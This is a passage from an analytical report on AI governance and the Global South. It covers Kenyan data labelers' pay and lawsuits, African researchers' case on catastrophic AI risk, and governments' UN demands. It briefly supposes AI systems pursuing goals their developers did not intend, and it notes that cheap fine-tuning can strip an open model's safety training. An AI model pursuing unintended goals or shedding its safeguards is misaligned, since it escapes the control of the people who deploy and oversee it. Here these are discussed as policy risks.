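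A more basic reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Karl Pearson, a committed eugenicist, developed the correlation coefficient, which researchers now use to measure racial bias. Gebru and Torres' history would count against a present-day argument that still relied on a eugenic assumption, such as the claim that some groups of people matter less because they are less intelligent. The claim that people may lose control of a system more capable than they are does not require ranking human beings, and whether it is right depends on how such systems behave. Origins can still suggest where to look for problems. If a field grew up among people who prized measured intelligence, it is reasonable to check whether its members take too little interest in harms that have nothing to do with intelligence.

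### The people who label the data

The claim about cheap labour has the most evidence, much of it from Kenya. Data workers tag photographs, annotate video, review text, test chatbots and moderate social media. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame, then started a second job as the human behind AI "sex bots", chatting with people he took to be lonely Americans. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that Susana Opazo, in Chile, films her own housework to train robots.

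Most figures on pay come from campaigners. *Life After Meta* (2026), by the wage research group WageIndicator, reports a survey of workers that the group ran with Kenya's Data Labelers Association during a wave of layoffs. In the previous month, men had earned an average of Ksh 26,107 (about $200) from their main platform or employer, and women Ksh 21,850. Adjusted for hours, 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, though that minimum does not legally apply to their own. Only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned enough to meet their living and work costs. Some men reported 229 paid hours in a month, or about 53 a week, and six in ten workers called the job mentally exhausting. Only 57 people answered, and all of them had volunteered to take part, so the survey cannot show what Kenyan data workers earn in general. Taken at face value,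 it suggests that most of the pay would be lawful even if the minimum wage covered these jobs, but still too low to live on.

Evidence of psychological injury comes mainly from the workers and their lawyers. Asia told Koebler that months of this work left him with insomnia, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and no sexual feeling. A 2024 lawsuit alleged severe PTSD, depression and anxiety among 140 former moderators, according to Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026). People who sue are not a random sample, so we can't infer from this number how common such injuries are. The journalist Justus Kiprono reports that the moderators had medical cover of only Ksh 50,000, or roughly $390. Their employer was Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi. Sama markets itself as an ethical firm that pays living wages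 and provides mental health support.

The dispute with Sama and its client Meta has lasted more than four years. The main dates come from *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026), the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Equidem's *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* and WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026).

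| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sues Sama and Meta over working conditions |
| March 2023 | Another 43 moderators go to court |
| April 2023 | A Kenyan judge rules that the employment court can hear the claim of unfair dismissal |
| May 2023 | More than 150 moderators for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI form a union |
| September 2024 | The Court of Appeal allows two cases involving 185 former moderators to go to trial |
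| February 2026 | Workers tell Swedish newspapers that they label intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses |
| 16 April 2026 | Sama gives 1,108 workers notice after Meta ends its contract |

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company based elsewhere, and that it did not employ the moderators. The moderators replied that Meta benefited from their work and controlled parts of it, according to *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026), an Italian version of the article by Atieno and colleagues. Equidem, a labour rights group, reports that the employment court found that Meta exercised real authority over the virtual workspace and could not escape responsibility merely because it had no contract with the workers. These rulings settle who has to answer the claims, but not whether they are true. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026)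 reports that in November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan rights group, was still calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Another 30 former moderators are suing for Sh3.6 billion, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

WeeTracker suggests that the workers who spoke about the smart glasses may have "signed their own termination notices". They had six days' warning. The timing of the layoffs is suspicious but doesn't prove a motive. In TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, a Sama executive calls such changes standard in the industry, and the company says it followed Kenyan redundancy law.

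Meta's departure may also affect later lawsuits. In a separate case over hate speech in Ethiopia, the High Court accepted jurisdiction because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). Sama stopped that work three months later. People who file after a company has left will find it harder to make the same argument.

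Workers have responded by organising. The Data Labelers Association has about 1,100 members, and CloudFactory, another outsourcing firm, now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects. More than a hundred people joined the online launch of Data Workers United in late November 2026. Dachwitz reports that the initiative plans two years of training and support for labour disputes, with a world congress in autumn 2027. The Berlin organisation Superrr and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, back the initiative. Its money comes from the philanthropic network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, so this attempt at independence still depends on a technology fortune for now.

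### Consultation without control

The Nairobi workers' experience helps explain why decolonial writers distrust consultation. Meta could have asked every worker how to improve the labelling guidelines and still ended the contract in April. Marie-Therese Png, who co-wrote *Decolonial AI*, made the same point about governments in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*. Png wrote that countries excluded from rule-making cannot protect their own interests or build capacity without remaining dependent, and that policies designed elsewhere get copied into places they do not suit. *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) contrasts "Inclusive AI governance", an agenda led by institutions in the Global North, with the concerns of writers aligned with the Global South, such as monopolies over infrastructure and the labour and minerals that go into AI. Png proposes restructuring the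 process of governance itself.

Others have reached similar conclusions from attending meetings. TEDIC's *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, which draws on events with more than 500 participants, calls the role of civil society in formal AI governance "largely symbolic", particularly for groups from the Global South. In Global Network Initiative's *Mapping Faultlines*, participants distinguish taking part in a discussion from setting its agenda. This distinction suggests judging any consultation by whether the people consulted could have stopped the project or changed it against the organiser's wishes.

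Mohamed and colleagues take a milder position. They describe three kinds of decolonisation, and only the first rejects imitation of the West outright. The second adds neglected forms of knowledge to existing ones, and the third puts the needs of marginalised people at the centre of research. They themselves propose that AI researchers question the politics of their technical work, learn from the people they usually teach, and build political communities with them. A sympathetic laboratory could adopt all these tactics without giving up ownership of anything.

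The stronger demands would transfer power:

- Ownership means that more AI production takes place outside wealthy countries, as Adams proposes, or that communities develop systems jointly and can direct them.
- Refusal means the ability to say no at an acceptable cost. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track because they did not see their interests in it.
- Redress includes the compensation that the moderators seek, and Equidem's call for binding law on companies' whole supply chains.
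- Data sovereignty gives a people authority over data about them, as in the Māori principles that Kereopa-Yorke recommends for the Pacific.
- Control of research is a smaller demand that some workers have already won. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, data workers choose the questions, study their own workplaces and publish the results as essays, comics or films.

These remedies assume that someone can legitimately act for the community, and a government is often poorly suited to that role. Atieno and colleagues report that Sama took its dispute with the moderators to Kenya's President. Kipruto's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* reports Kenyan gig workers' complaint that three clauses of a 2024 business bill favoured foreign investors over them. These workers could gain very little from data sovereignty if it means that the state controls the data.

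### Does "colonial" explain more than "unequal"?

At a meeting of data workers in Nairobi, a speaker compared today's technology companies to the Imperial British East Africa Company, which once governed the region for Britain. "We are just products, part of their operation," she said, in Koebler's account. The comparison captures the workers' lack of any say, but today's companies do not have the powers of government that company had. Sama had to ask a Kenyan president for help, and Kenyan judges have ruled against Meta.

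Much of the Nairobi case can be explained without a theory of empire. Companies send work to places with low wages, good internet connections and plenty of English speakers, and workers who are easy to replace have little bargaining power. Something similar happened in Barcelona, in a rich country that once had an empire. The contractor Telus cut 2,062 jobs there in 2025 when its contract with Meta ended, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). The main unions in Barcelona agreed a redundancy package, while the workers in Nairobi got six days' notice. Spain's stronger unions and labour law could account for that difference.

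More than half of the workers in the Barcelona case had also started legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin, which fits the colonial account better. If the allegation is true, moderators in the same city earned different amounts according to where they came from. The gap between rich and poor countries does not explain that, or why New Zealand tried its child welfare algorithm on Māori. British rule is also the reason Kenya has so many English speakers.

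Other evidence for the colonial account is weaker than it looks. Mohamed and colleagues point out that many ghost workers live in former colonies, but so do most of the world's low-paid workers, and companies looking only for low wages would hire in much the same places. A proper test would compare countries with similar wages and skills but different colonial histories. Mohamed and colleagues also quote a prediction that developing countries will depend economically on whichever power supplies their AI, China or the United States. Dependence on China would be a serious inequality of power, but for most of these countries it would not continue an earlier colonial relationship.

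The theory may also fit any outcome. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. A decolonial critic can call this collaboration by a local elite, and would have called it resistance if the government had sided with the workers. Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn against reducing the world to "the West and the rest" and against speaking for the oppressed.

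Whether the problem is called inequality or colonialism matters most for the remedy. If the problem in Nairobi is income inequality, higher pay, better medical care and longer notice would largely solve it. On the colonial account, a well-paid moderator with no say over the work, the data or the rules would still have a grievance. Evidence about wages and injuries cannot decide between these views, because the views differ over whether people are entitled to control as well as fair treatment.

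## The case that catastrophic AI risk is a Global Majority concern

Some African researchers want a say over AI for different reasons. They worry about systems that could outperform people at most mental work, expect poorer countries to suffer badly if such systems go wrong, and don't want to leave the subject to the countries that build them. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) makes this case at length. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, to which Grace Chege also belongs.

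They use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people and can pursue long-term goals with little supervision. In 2024 they expected the leading models to reach that level within five to ten years. Their "Global South" includes more than 130 countries and leaves out China and Singapore.

### Six risks and unequal vulnerability

For five of the six risks, the argument is that AI could do a certain kind of damage anywhere, but many poorer countries have a weakness that would make that damage worse.

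| Risk | How highly capable AI could cause it | Why poorer countries may be more exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Economic decline | Companies automate work they now send abroad, first online services and later manual jobs | Cheap labour is their main advantage in trade |
| Worse armed conflict | Autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and new bioweapons let small groups do more damage | Conflict is already common; Africa had about 31 conflicts involving states in 2020 |
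| Lasting authoritarianism | AI agents track, censor and threaten dissidents without a break | Corrupt courts, underfunded civil society, weak data protection |
| Manipulation | Systems that know their users well win their trust | More trust in AI and less schooling |
| Cultural subordination | Western data and Western ideas of a good answer shape models that everyone uses | Western culture already dominates |
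| Mass death | AI pursues goals its developers did not intend | No particular weakness |

The argument about authoritarianism is probably the strongest. A ruler who wants to crush a protest depends on soldiers and police who may refuse, and this check can work even where the courts don't. AI weapons that obey every order would remove this check. The historical part of the argument is weaker. Abungu and colleagues call it "infinitely likely" that long habits of repression embolden later rulers, yet they also describe a wave of democratisation since the 1970s.

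Militias can get weapons they could never build, so a lack of expertise and computing power does not rule out their using advanced AI weapons in armed conflict. Foreign states have already been accused of sending drones and other arms to both sides in Sudan, smugglers move commercial drones, and prices are falling.

The argument that AI could manipulate people more easily in Global Majority countries relies on surveys showing more trust in AI in Brazil, China, India and South Africa than in rich countries, and on research linking less education to belief in scientific misinformation. Neither measures whether chatbots do manipulate people in those countries more easily.

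Weak health systems and poor cyber defences could make an AI catastrophe worse in Global Majority countries, but they are only one part of those countries' exposure. Abungu and colleagues discuss engineered pathogens and attacks on infrastructure but don't develop either point, and Wiaterek and colleagues say only that security threats may do the most harm to "those who are least prepared". That inference is reasonable, since an outbreak should kill more people where hospitals are few and vaccines arrive late. But recorded deaths from COVID-19 were lower per head in much of Africa than in Europe, partly because Africans are younger and partly because many deaths went uncounted. Hackers also have fewer targets in a country with few computerised power stations.

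An essay from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, starts from the same premise but puts AI's present and near-term risks to the Global South first. If vulnerability helps determine what counts as an existential risk, a society could face one without a superintelligent machine. Unequal vulnerability is a reason to worry about many hazards, so it cannot by itself show that highly capable AI should take priority over surveillance or drought.

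### A danger that other people chose

Mass death doesn't fit the pattern of unequal harm, because human extinction would spare nobody. But Abungu and colleagues think it would be particularly unjust for people in the Global South to die from a technology that other countries developed and mainly profit from.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) illustrates the general principle with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing you and your family. You refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the GPT-5 model. Nobody knows the probability of disaster in Altman's case, and the stakes are far higher. The driver also asked his passengers first, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the other eight billion people.

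The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which drops below one half at the 35th release.

The main difficulty is defining consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but if every person could refuse a technology that affects everyone, one objector could stop it. Any weaker rule "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", a phrase Häggström quotes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Häggström accepts that medical consent does not transfer to AI and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

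In Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, the South African columnist Steven Boykey Sidley wants to put AI to a public vote, though he admits to having "no idea" what the ballot paper should ask. A vote in one country also does little for most of the world. An American election can show whether Americans accept the risk, but Kenyans have no vote in it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) looks instead for a duty of states to regulate AI. It argues that the precautionary principle can justify regulation without conclusive evidence of existential risk, and applies the principle under international human rights law. Such a duty could protect people who have no vote, but someone would still have to enforce it against the United States or China.

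People given a say might also choose to accept the risk. A village without a doctor could gain more from a capable medical model than Stockholm would, and the surveys that Abungu and colleagues cite find more optimism about AI in developing countries. However, the forum post *The Perpetual Technological Cage* predicts that everyone will share the risks of superintelligence while the benefits go mainly to the United States or China. If that is right, the village would be accepting the risk without getting the medical help. The argument from imposed risk is therefore a reason to ask people whether they accept the risk, but it doesn't show how they would answer.

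### Can bystanders affect the outcome?

Global Majority countries need some power to back their claim to a say in AI governance. Domestic law gives them little, because people can reach a foreign model through a virtual private network and the data centres may be abroad. Abungu and colleagues therefore recommend expert study groups on highly capable AI and coalitions to put pressure on AI companies and Western governments.

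In an earlier paper, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) look for stronger forms of leverage. They assume that misaligned AI could cause a global catastrophe and ask what developing countries could do to prevent it. This time Singapore counts as part of the Global South, and the argument relies heavily on Singapore and India.

A country that hosts large computing infrastructure can require users to report big training runs, require data centres to verify their customers' identities, and send inspectors without warning. India had four of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in 2023, the fastest ranked 75th, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced more than a gigawatt of data centre capacity there.

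This leverage looks weaker in 2026. The paper assumed 10 megawatts was enough to train the most capable models, but the largest training sites now use hundreds of megawatts or more. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute could also train elsewhere if Indian rules became inconvenient. The paper concedes that American regulation is probably the main way to control these companies. Indian inspectors could still help enforce an American or international rule.

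In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and pick the better ones. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its scores guide the first model's further training. Workers in Kenya did some of this labelling for about $13 to $16 a day. The paper proposes higher minimum wages, more psychological support and heavier taxes on the industry, which would raise the cost of RLHF, and so of building highly capable AI.

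Better pay may be right for other reasons, but it's a poor way to prevent a catastrophe. RLHF helps make models safer, and developers might do less of it if it cost more. The paper assumes that companies would not want to release severely misaligned models, but acknowledges that rich companies could absorb the cost and that other methods might replace RLHF. Developers now also rely on feedback from AI and on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. When Meta left Sama in April 2026, it showed how quickly a client can leave Nairobi.

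Fine-tuning an open model, which means training it further, now takes far less hardware. One method cut the memory needed for a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 gigabytes to about 48, which fits on a single GPU. A developer in Bangalore could therefore turn a safe open model into a dangerous one. The paper recommends that such developers assess the risks, report problems to the government and get approval before releasing anything that looks severely dangerous.

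This point still holds because anyone can download and alter the strongest open models, although these now come from China and the paper focused mainly on Meta's. It gives India a responsibility more than a means of control, because Indian law can't stop someone in another country from altering a model. It is also in some tension with the 2024 paper, which doubts that fine-tuning on local data could change a model's Western values. If one GPU is enough to undo a model's safety training, its cultural assumptions may be easier to alter than that paper suggests.

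Developing countries have often changed international agreements. In 2001 they won a declaration that let governments override drug patents to protect public health, after South Africa led the argument for putting patients' needs ahead of patent rights. In 2015 India helped secure lighter obligations for developing countries in the Paris climate agreement.

In both cases they won more freedom for themselves, which is easier than restraining a superpower. The paper's closest parallel is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where non-aligned states pushed for a fairer review process but the nuclear powers kept their weapons. The paper also acknowledges that this influence could work against safety. Governments that consider highly capable AI essential to their countries' development may support weak rules, especially if they are left out of the negotiations.

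This form of leverage has held up best of the four. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", and Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). El Salvador and Estonia co-chair the UN's Global Dialogue (United Nations, *Media stakeout*, 2026). An agreement among only the few states that build frontier AI would bypass most of this leverage.

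### The groups doing the work

ILINA researchers helped write both papers and Chege's essay on open models. The programme teaches a seminar on AI safety governance and runs a fellowship for junior researchers. Its funding appeal, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, lists a stipend of $12,000.

Other groups have joined it, some with a broader idea of safety. In September 2025, Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) said Africa still had no dedicated policy centre or research institute for AI safety. A hub in Cape Town opened two months later. The details below come from AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025), UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub*, *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a funding appeal by AI Safety East Africa, and Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South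 AI Safety Research Network* (2026).

| Group | Work | Size or funding |
|---|---|---|
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, Cape Town | Safety frameworks, policy research, a planned honours course | Canadian and British public money |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, Cape Town | Research placements with international mentors | About $20,500 per fellow, with money for six |
| AI Safety East Africa | Courses for learners from six countries | 40 learners, of whom 22 finished; short of money |
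| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Links organisations that want a larger part in AI safety | Launched at the Delhi summit, February 2026 |

These are small numbers for a continent of well over a billion people. The two Abungu papers also rely on argument and offer no new measurements of how much worse an AI-enabled attack would be in a poor country. The ILINA Program has begun to look for that kind of evidence. In *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, it asks fellows to test how people could misuse models for manipulation, surveillance or biological attacks, and to map harms in the Global South that would not happen without frontier AI.

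### Whose agenda?

Critics say that the existential-risk field, which grew up mostly in Britain and the United States, is recruiting the Global Majority to its own cause. They can cite ILINA's own documents. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* invited research on how to get governments in the Global South "to be more concerned about the existential risks" of highly capable AI, which assumes that those governments ought to be more concerned. The 2023 paper gives decolonial critics an even stronger example. It recognised that few countries would willingly tax their own data-labelling industry, and suggested aid and loan conditions as an incentive.

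Others object to the order of priorities. The New Times' *The Global South can't afford to sit out the AI debate*, a Rwandan opinion piece, argues that helping people whom AI already excludes, such as Tuareg whose single names a system may reject, should come before addressing threats to humanity's future. Shihana Mohamed (2026), in *Strategic Blindness at UNGA 81*, complains that attention to superintelligence and "killer robots" pushed women's rights aside at the UN. Experiments can test whether one concern distracts from another, but their results would not resolve the complaint about who sets the agenda.

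Part of the reply is that African researchers have changed the agenda. Most of the 2024 paper is about jobs, war, dictatorship and culture, topics chosen because of conditions in poorer countries. ILINA's newer list of research areas begins with African policymaking and no longer includes persuading governments to worry about existential risk. The 2023 paper says that preventing an AI catastrophe is not "obviously the most significant problem" anyone could work on. The concern also extends beyond Western laboratories. The UN's scientific panel, which has members from every region, has warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

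This work's rivals also receive foreign funding. Canada and Britain pay for the Cape Town hub, and an American fortune supports the data workers' new organisation. Foreign funding would matter most if an African group concluded that catastrophic risk deserved less attention than its donors believed. Publishing that conclusion would put funding at risk for a group that, like ILINA, had raised money by promising work on existential risk.

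## The case for putting access, development and sovereignty first

Many Global Majority governments worry more about lacking access to powerful AI than about its dangers. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, they asked for infrastructure, training, technology transfer and national control over AI. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, counted 128 delegations that raised AI that year, up from five in 2022, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

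*The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) contrasts misuse with "missed use". Countries with large AI industries worry mainly about misuse and loss of control, while developing countries worry more about missing out on what AI could do for farming, health and education.

Developing countries have reason to fear falling behind. *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, reports that 94% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with only 23% in low-income countries. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimates that closing the gap by 2030 would cost $2.6 to $2.8 trillion. According to Danish, governments that adopt AI too quickly expose people to risks that nobody understands yet, but if they move too slowly, other countries take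 the gains.

How much developing countries would lose by waiting is very uncertain. The World Bank has said that AI could bring them a century's worth of development within a decade, if they fix their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The IMF estimates that AI would add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade, or roughly 0.4% a year. If the World Bank is right, almost any delay would be a disaster. On the IMF's figure, a two-year delay would reduce output by less than 1%, and a government might reasonably accept that loss to avoid a serious accident.

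Much of this agenda, such as bringing electricity to villages that lack it, doesn't conflict with safety. It can conflict in two narrower cases. Rich countries may withhold the best chips and models in the name of safety, which is what Pakistan meant by "gatekeeping". Developing countries may also adopt their own rules that local start-ups can't afford to follow.

### What governments said at the UN

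The speakers shared a theme but asked for quite different things. The summary below draws mainly on the statements that Jahangir and Hendrix collected.

| Country | What it wanted or offered | Attitude to rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Partners for its young entrepreneurs | Wary of fear as a basis for policy |
| India | Each nation's right to develop its own models | National choice first |
| Barbados | A chance for every state to shape the rules | Favours common rules |
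| South Africa | An African role in rule-making, more processing of minerals in Africa | Wants a global framework |
| DR Congo | A fund for capacity-building, a link between minerals and AI infrastructure | Supports the UN's Global Dialogue |
| Argentina | Tax incentives and limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents | Opposes regulating in advance |

"We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the UN General Assembly on behalf of President Bola Tinubu. *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (Premium Times, 2026) compares AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. The comparison works for misuse but doesn't address worries about loss of control, because a knife can't act on its own. Nigeria also accepts that countries can't manage every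 danger alone, since the speech lists cyberattacks among the threats that exploit gaps between national responses.

South Africa took the risks more seriously. Its UN ambassador, Mxolisi Nkosi, warned that AI without guardrails could have a "devastating impact", and pointed out that technology companies themselves had called for slower development. *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81* (Molobela, 2026) reports that Nkosi wanted the Assembly to commit countries to a global framework. The view of AI's dangers in Nigeria's speech was closer to that of Donald Trump, who called fears about AI a "hoax", than to South Africa's.

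India and Barbados both want more control over AI, but their sizes suit them to different kinds of control. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to shape its own "ecosystem" of models and uses, though he warned that misuse of AI could sharpen bias, according to IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026). India has the engineers and the market to act on that right. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and will probably never train a frontier model, so its best chance of control is through the rules that bind those who do. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that a technology affecting every state needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". The prime minister of Belize, another small state, pointed out that national laws alone cannot regulate a technology that crosses every border.

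State control can also leave citizens worse off. A government with its own models and data centres can use them for surveillance as easily as for health care. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, left human rights out of its statement on AI.

Argentina and Malaysia disagree about what a country should accept in return for investment. CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026) reports that President Javier Milei told the Assembly that Argentina has the minerals, energy and talent to compete at every stage of AI production and wants to be the most competitive place in the world for it. Política Argentina's *Milei desafió las regulaciones sobre IA* (2026) reports that he argued against preventive controls and said that prudence does not mean fear. If limited liability prevents people harmed by an AI agent from recovering their full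 losses, Argentines would be paying part of the cost of attracting these companies.

Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, said that the Global South "cannot simply become a destination for data centres" while others make the decisions. IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) reports that he also objected to developing countries supplying the water, energy and land while most of the profit goes elsewhere. India and Milei both resist outside rules, but India wants the nation to direct AI, while Milei objects to any government directing it.

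### Cobalt as a bargaining chip

South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo tied their demands to minerals. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said Africa "must have a stake" in AI rules. ABC Color's *Sudáfrica reclama para África un papel en la gestión de minerales críticos* (2026) reports that in the same speech he asked for an African role in managing the continent's critical minerals. Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, described her country as the world's leading producer of cobalt and a major power in copper, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026).

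Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had too little part in writing. Her argument was partly about justice. allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) includes her among several leaders from French-speaking Africa who complained that power, wealth and the right to set rules are still shared unequally around the world.

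Minerals do give Congo some power. It mines well over half of the world's cobalt, and when it suspended exports in February 2025, prices rose sharply. But most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and electronics, and chips need very little of it, so a cut in supply would hurt carmakers long before it affected AI laboratories. China also refines most of the world's cobalt, so Congo would need its own refineries to decide who gets the refined metal. Lamola's call for more processing in Africa addresses this weakness, though refineries take years to build and use a lot of electricity.

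### Imported rules and the Brussels effect

Rules made in rich countries can reach poorer ones that never agreed to them. The best-known case is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A company that has to follow EU rules in Europe may follow them everywhere, because one product is cheaper to make than two. Other governments may also copy EU laws, sometimes with the support of companies that already comply.

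When companies apply one market's rules in other markets, small countries get the benefit free. If a European requirement makes a recruitment tool less biased, applicants in Accra may get the better version without Ghana hiring inspectors. But this happens only if the company finds it hard to treat markets separately, and AI companies often don't find it hard. In 2024 Meta withheld image-handling versions of its Llama model from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty, and released them elsewhere.

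Copying the law is riskier. The EU's AI Act requires anyone who makes a high-risk system, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, to manage its risks, document how it works and show that it meets the requirements before selling it. National authorities must then check the documents, investigate suspicious systems and impose fines, which for the worst breaches can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. This takes technical standards, trained assessors and courts that can weigh the evidence. Even the EU has struggled, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, partly because the standards weren't ready.

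Suppose a country with three officials for AI passes the same law. The officials can't test a foreign company's model, and the company would rather leave a small market than pay 7% of its global turnover, so the fine wouldn't deter it. But the officials can visit a local start-up's office, so the law weighs most heavily on the firms that the government hoped to encourage. LaForge also warns that licensing and intrusive reporting requirements could "introduce human rights risks" in Nairobi or Brasília, presumably because a government could use them against its critics.

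LaForge has better evidence about who writes the rules than about their effects. A review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023 found that two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China and 7% from Latin America and Africa. The damage to start-ups and adoption, by contrast, is a prediction. Brazil is also an awkward example, because its AI bill looks more workable than most in Latin America. Peru's much vaguer law puts little burden on start-ups but also protects nobody.

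Danish prefers a "smart mix" to copying any single law. A country would adopt some broad rules for risks that occur everywhere, add specific ones for high-impact industries, and revise both as it learns what works. This better suits countries with limited capacity to enforce rules, because many already have competent regulators in some fields. With some training, a central bank that inspects lenders could also inspect their credit-scoring software, without waiting for a new AI authority.

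### Two offers of help

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China promoted a broad package of training and infrastructure for developing countries, along with its own bid for more influence over AI governance, according to *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026). The offer now has an institution, the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

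The language of the chair's statement, reproduced in Beijing Review's *Full text* (2026), closely matches what developing countries ask for. It gives "prominence" to capacity-building, calls for urgent action on the "unfair distribution of power" so that the Global South can benefit equally, and encourages open-source AI. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the conference that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that his country was ready to develop AI with partners including China.

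Open models may be the most valuable part of the offer, because a country that has downloaded one can keep using it after a dispute with China. But China has not promised further releases. The chair's statement expresses respect for "the independent choices of enterprises", which leaves Chinese companies free to stop publishing their models.

The United States offers stronger technology on stricter political terms. An executive order of July 2025 promotes the export of complete American AI packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Since December 2025 the United States has also led Pax Silica, a coalition on chips, computing power and critical minerals. In The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), Emrys Schoemaker of the Geneva Graduate Institute describes membership of Pax Silica as conditional on geopolitical alignment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google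 DeepMind, has proposed a standards body based in the United States, with industry funding, to vet frontier models before they go on sale there. Schoemaker thinks this proposal would fit in with Pax Silica.

Schoemaker complains that countries with little capacity now have to ask which bloc to join. Europe can bargain because it has a large market and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for producing advanced chips. A poorer state is told to accept one patron or another. Its decision then lends legitimacy to the patron's rules, and whether it could help write different ones is no longer discussed. Every state can take part in the UN's process, but the UN has no chips to provide. Changing supplier is also slow and expensive once a ministry has trained its staff on one company's systems and stored its records in that company's cloud.

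A country is still better off with offers from two suppliers than from one. When the United States withdrew its support for Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, Egypt got the money from the Soviet Union. A country today can run a Chinese open model on American chips, as long as it can buy the chips. Saudi Arabia is setting up an international network of centres for AI capacity-building, so help can also come from outside the two blocs. But rivalry between suppliers mostly benefits the countries they want to win over, so India can expect good terms from both, while Belize may have to accept worse ones.

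Schoemaker favours regional collaboration. LaForge similarly proposes a forum that could pool AI resources, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, buys vaccines for many countries at once. Cost is an argument for pooling. Danish cites a suggestion that countries will spend about $1.3 trillion by 2030 on their own data centres, models and supply chains, roughly half the cost of closing the global gap in internet access. A shared data centre in East Africa would be cheaper than six national ones, though each government would have to trust the host with its data.

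### Does safety speed up adoption?

Wiaterek and colleagues reject the assumption behind all the arguments so far, that safety slows a country's development. They argue that safety measures fit a technology to local conditions, give people enough confidence to use it, and reassure investors that the rules will stay stable. On this view, a government slows its country's development by putting off safety until the country has caught up.

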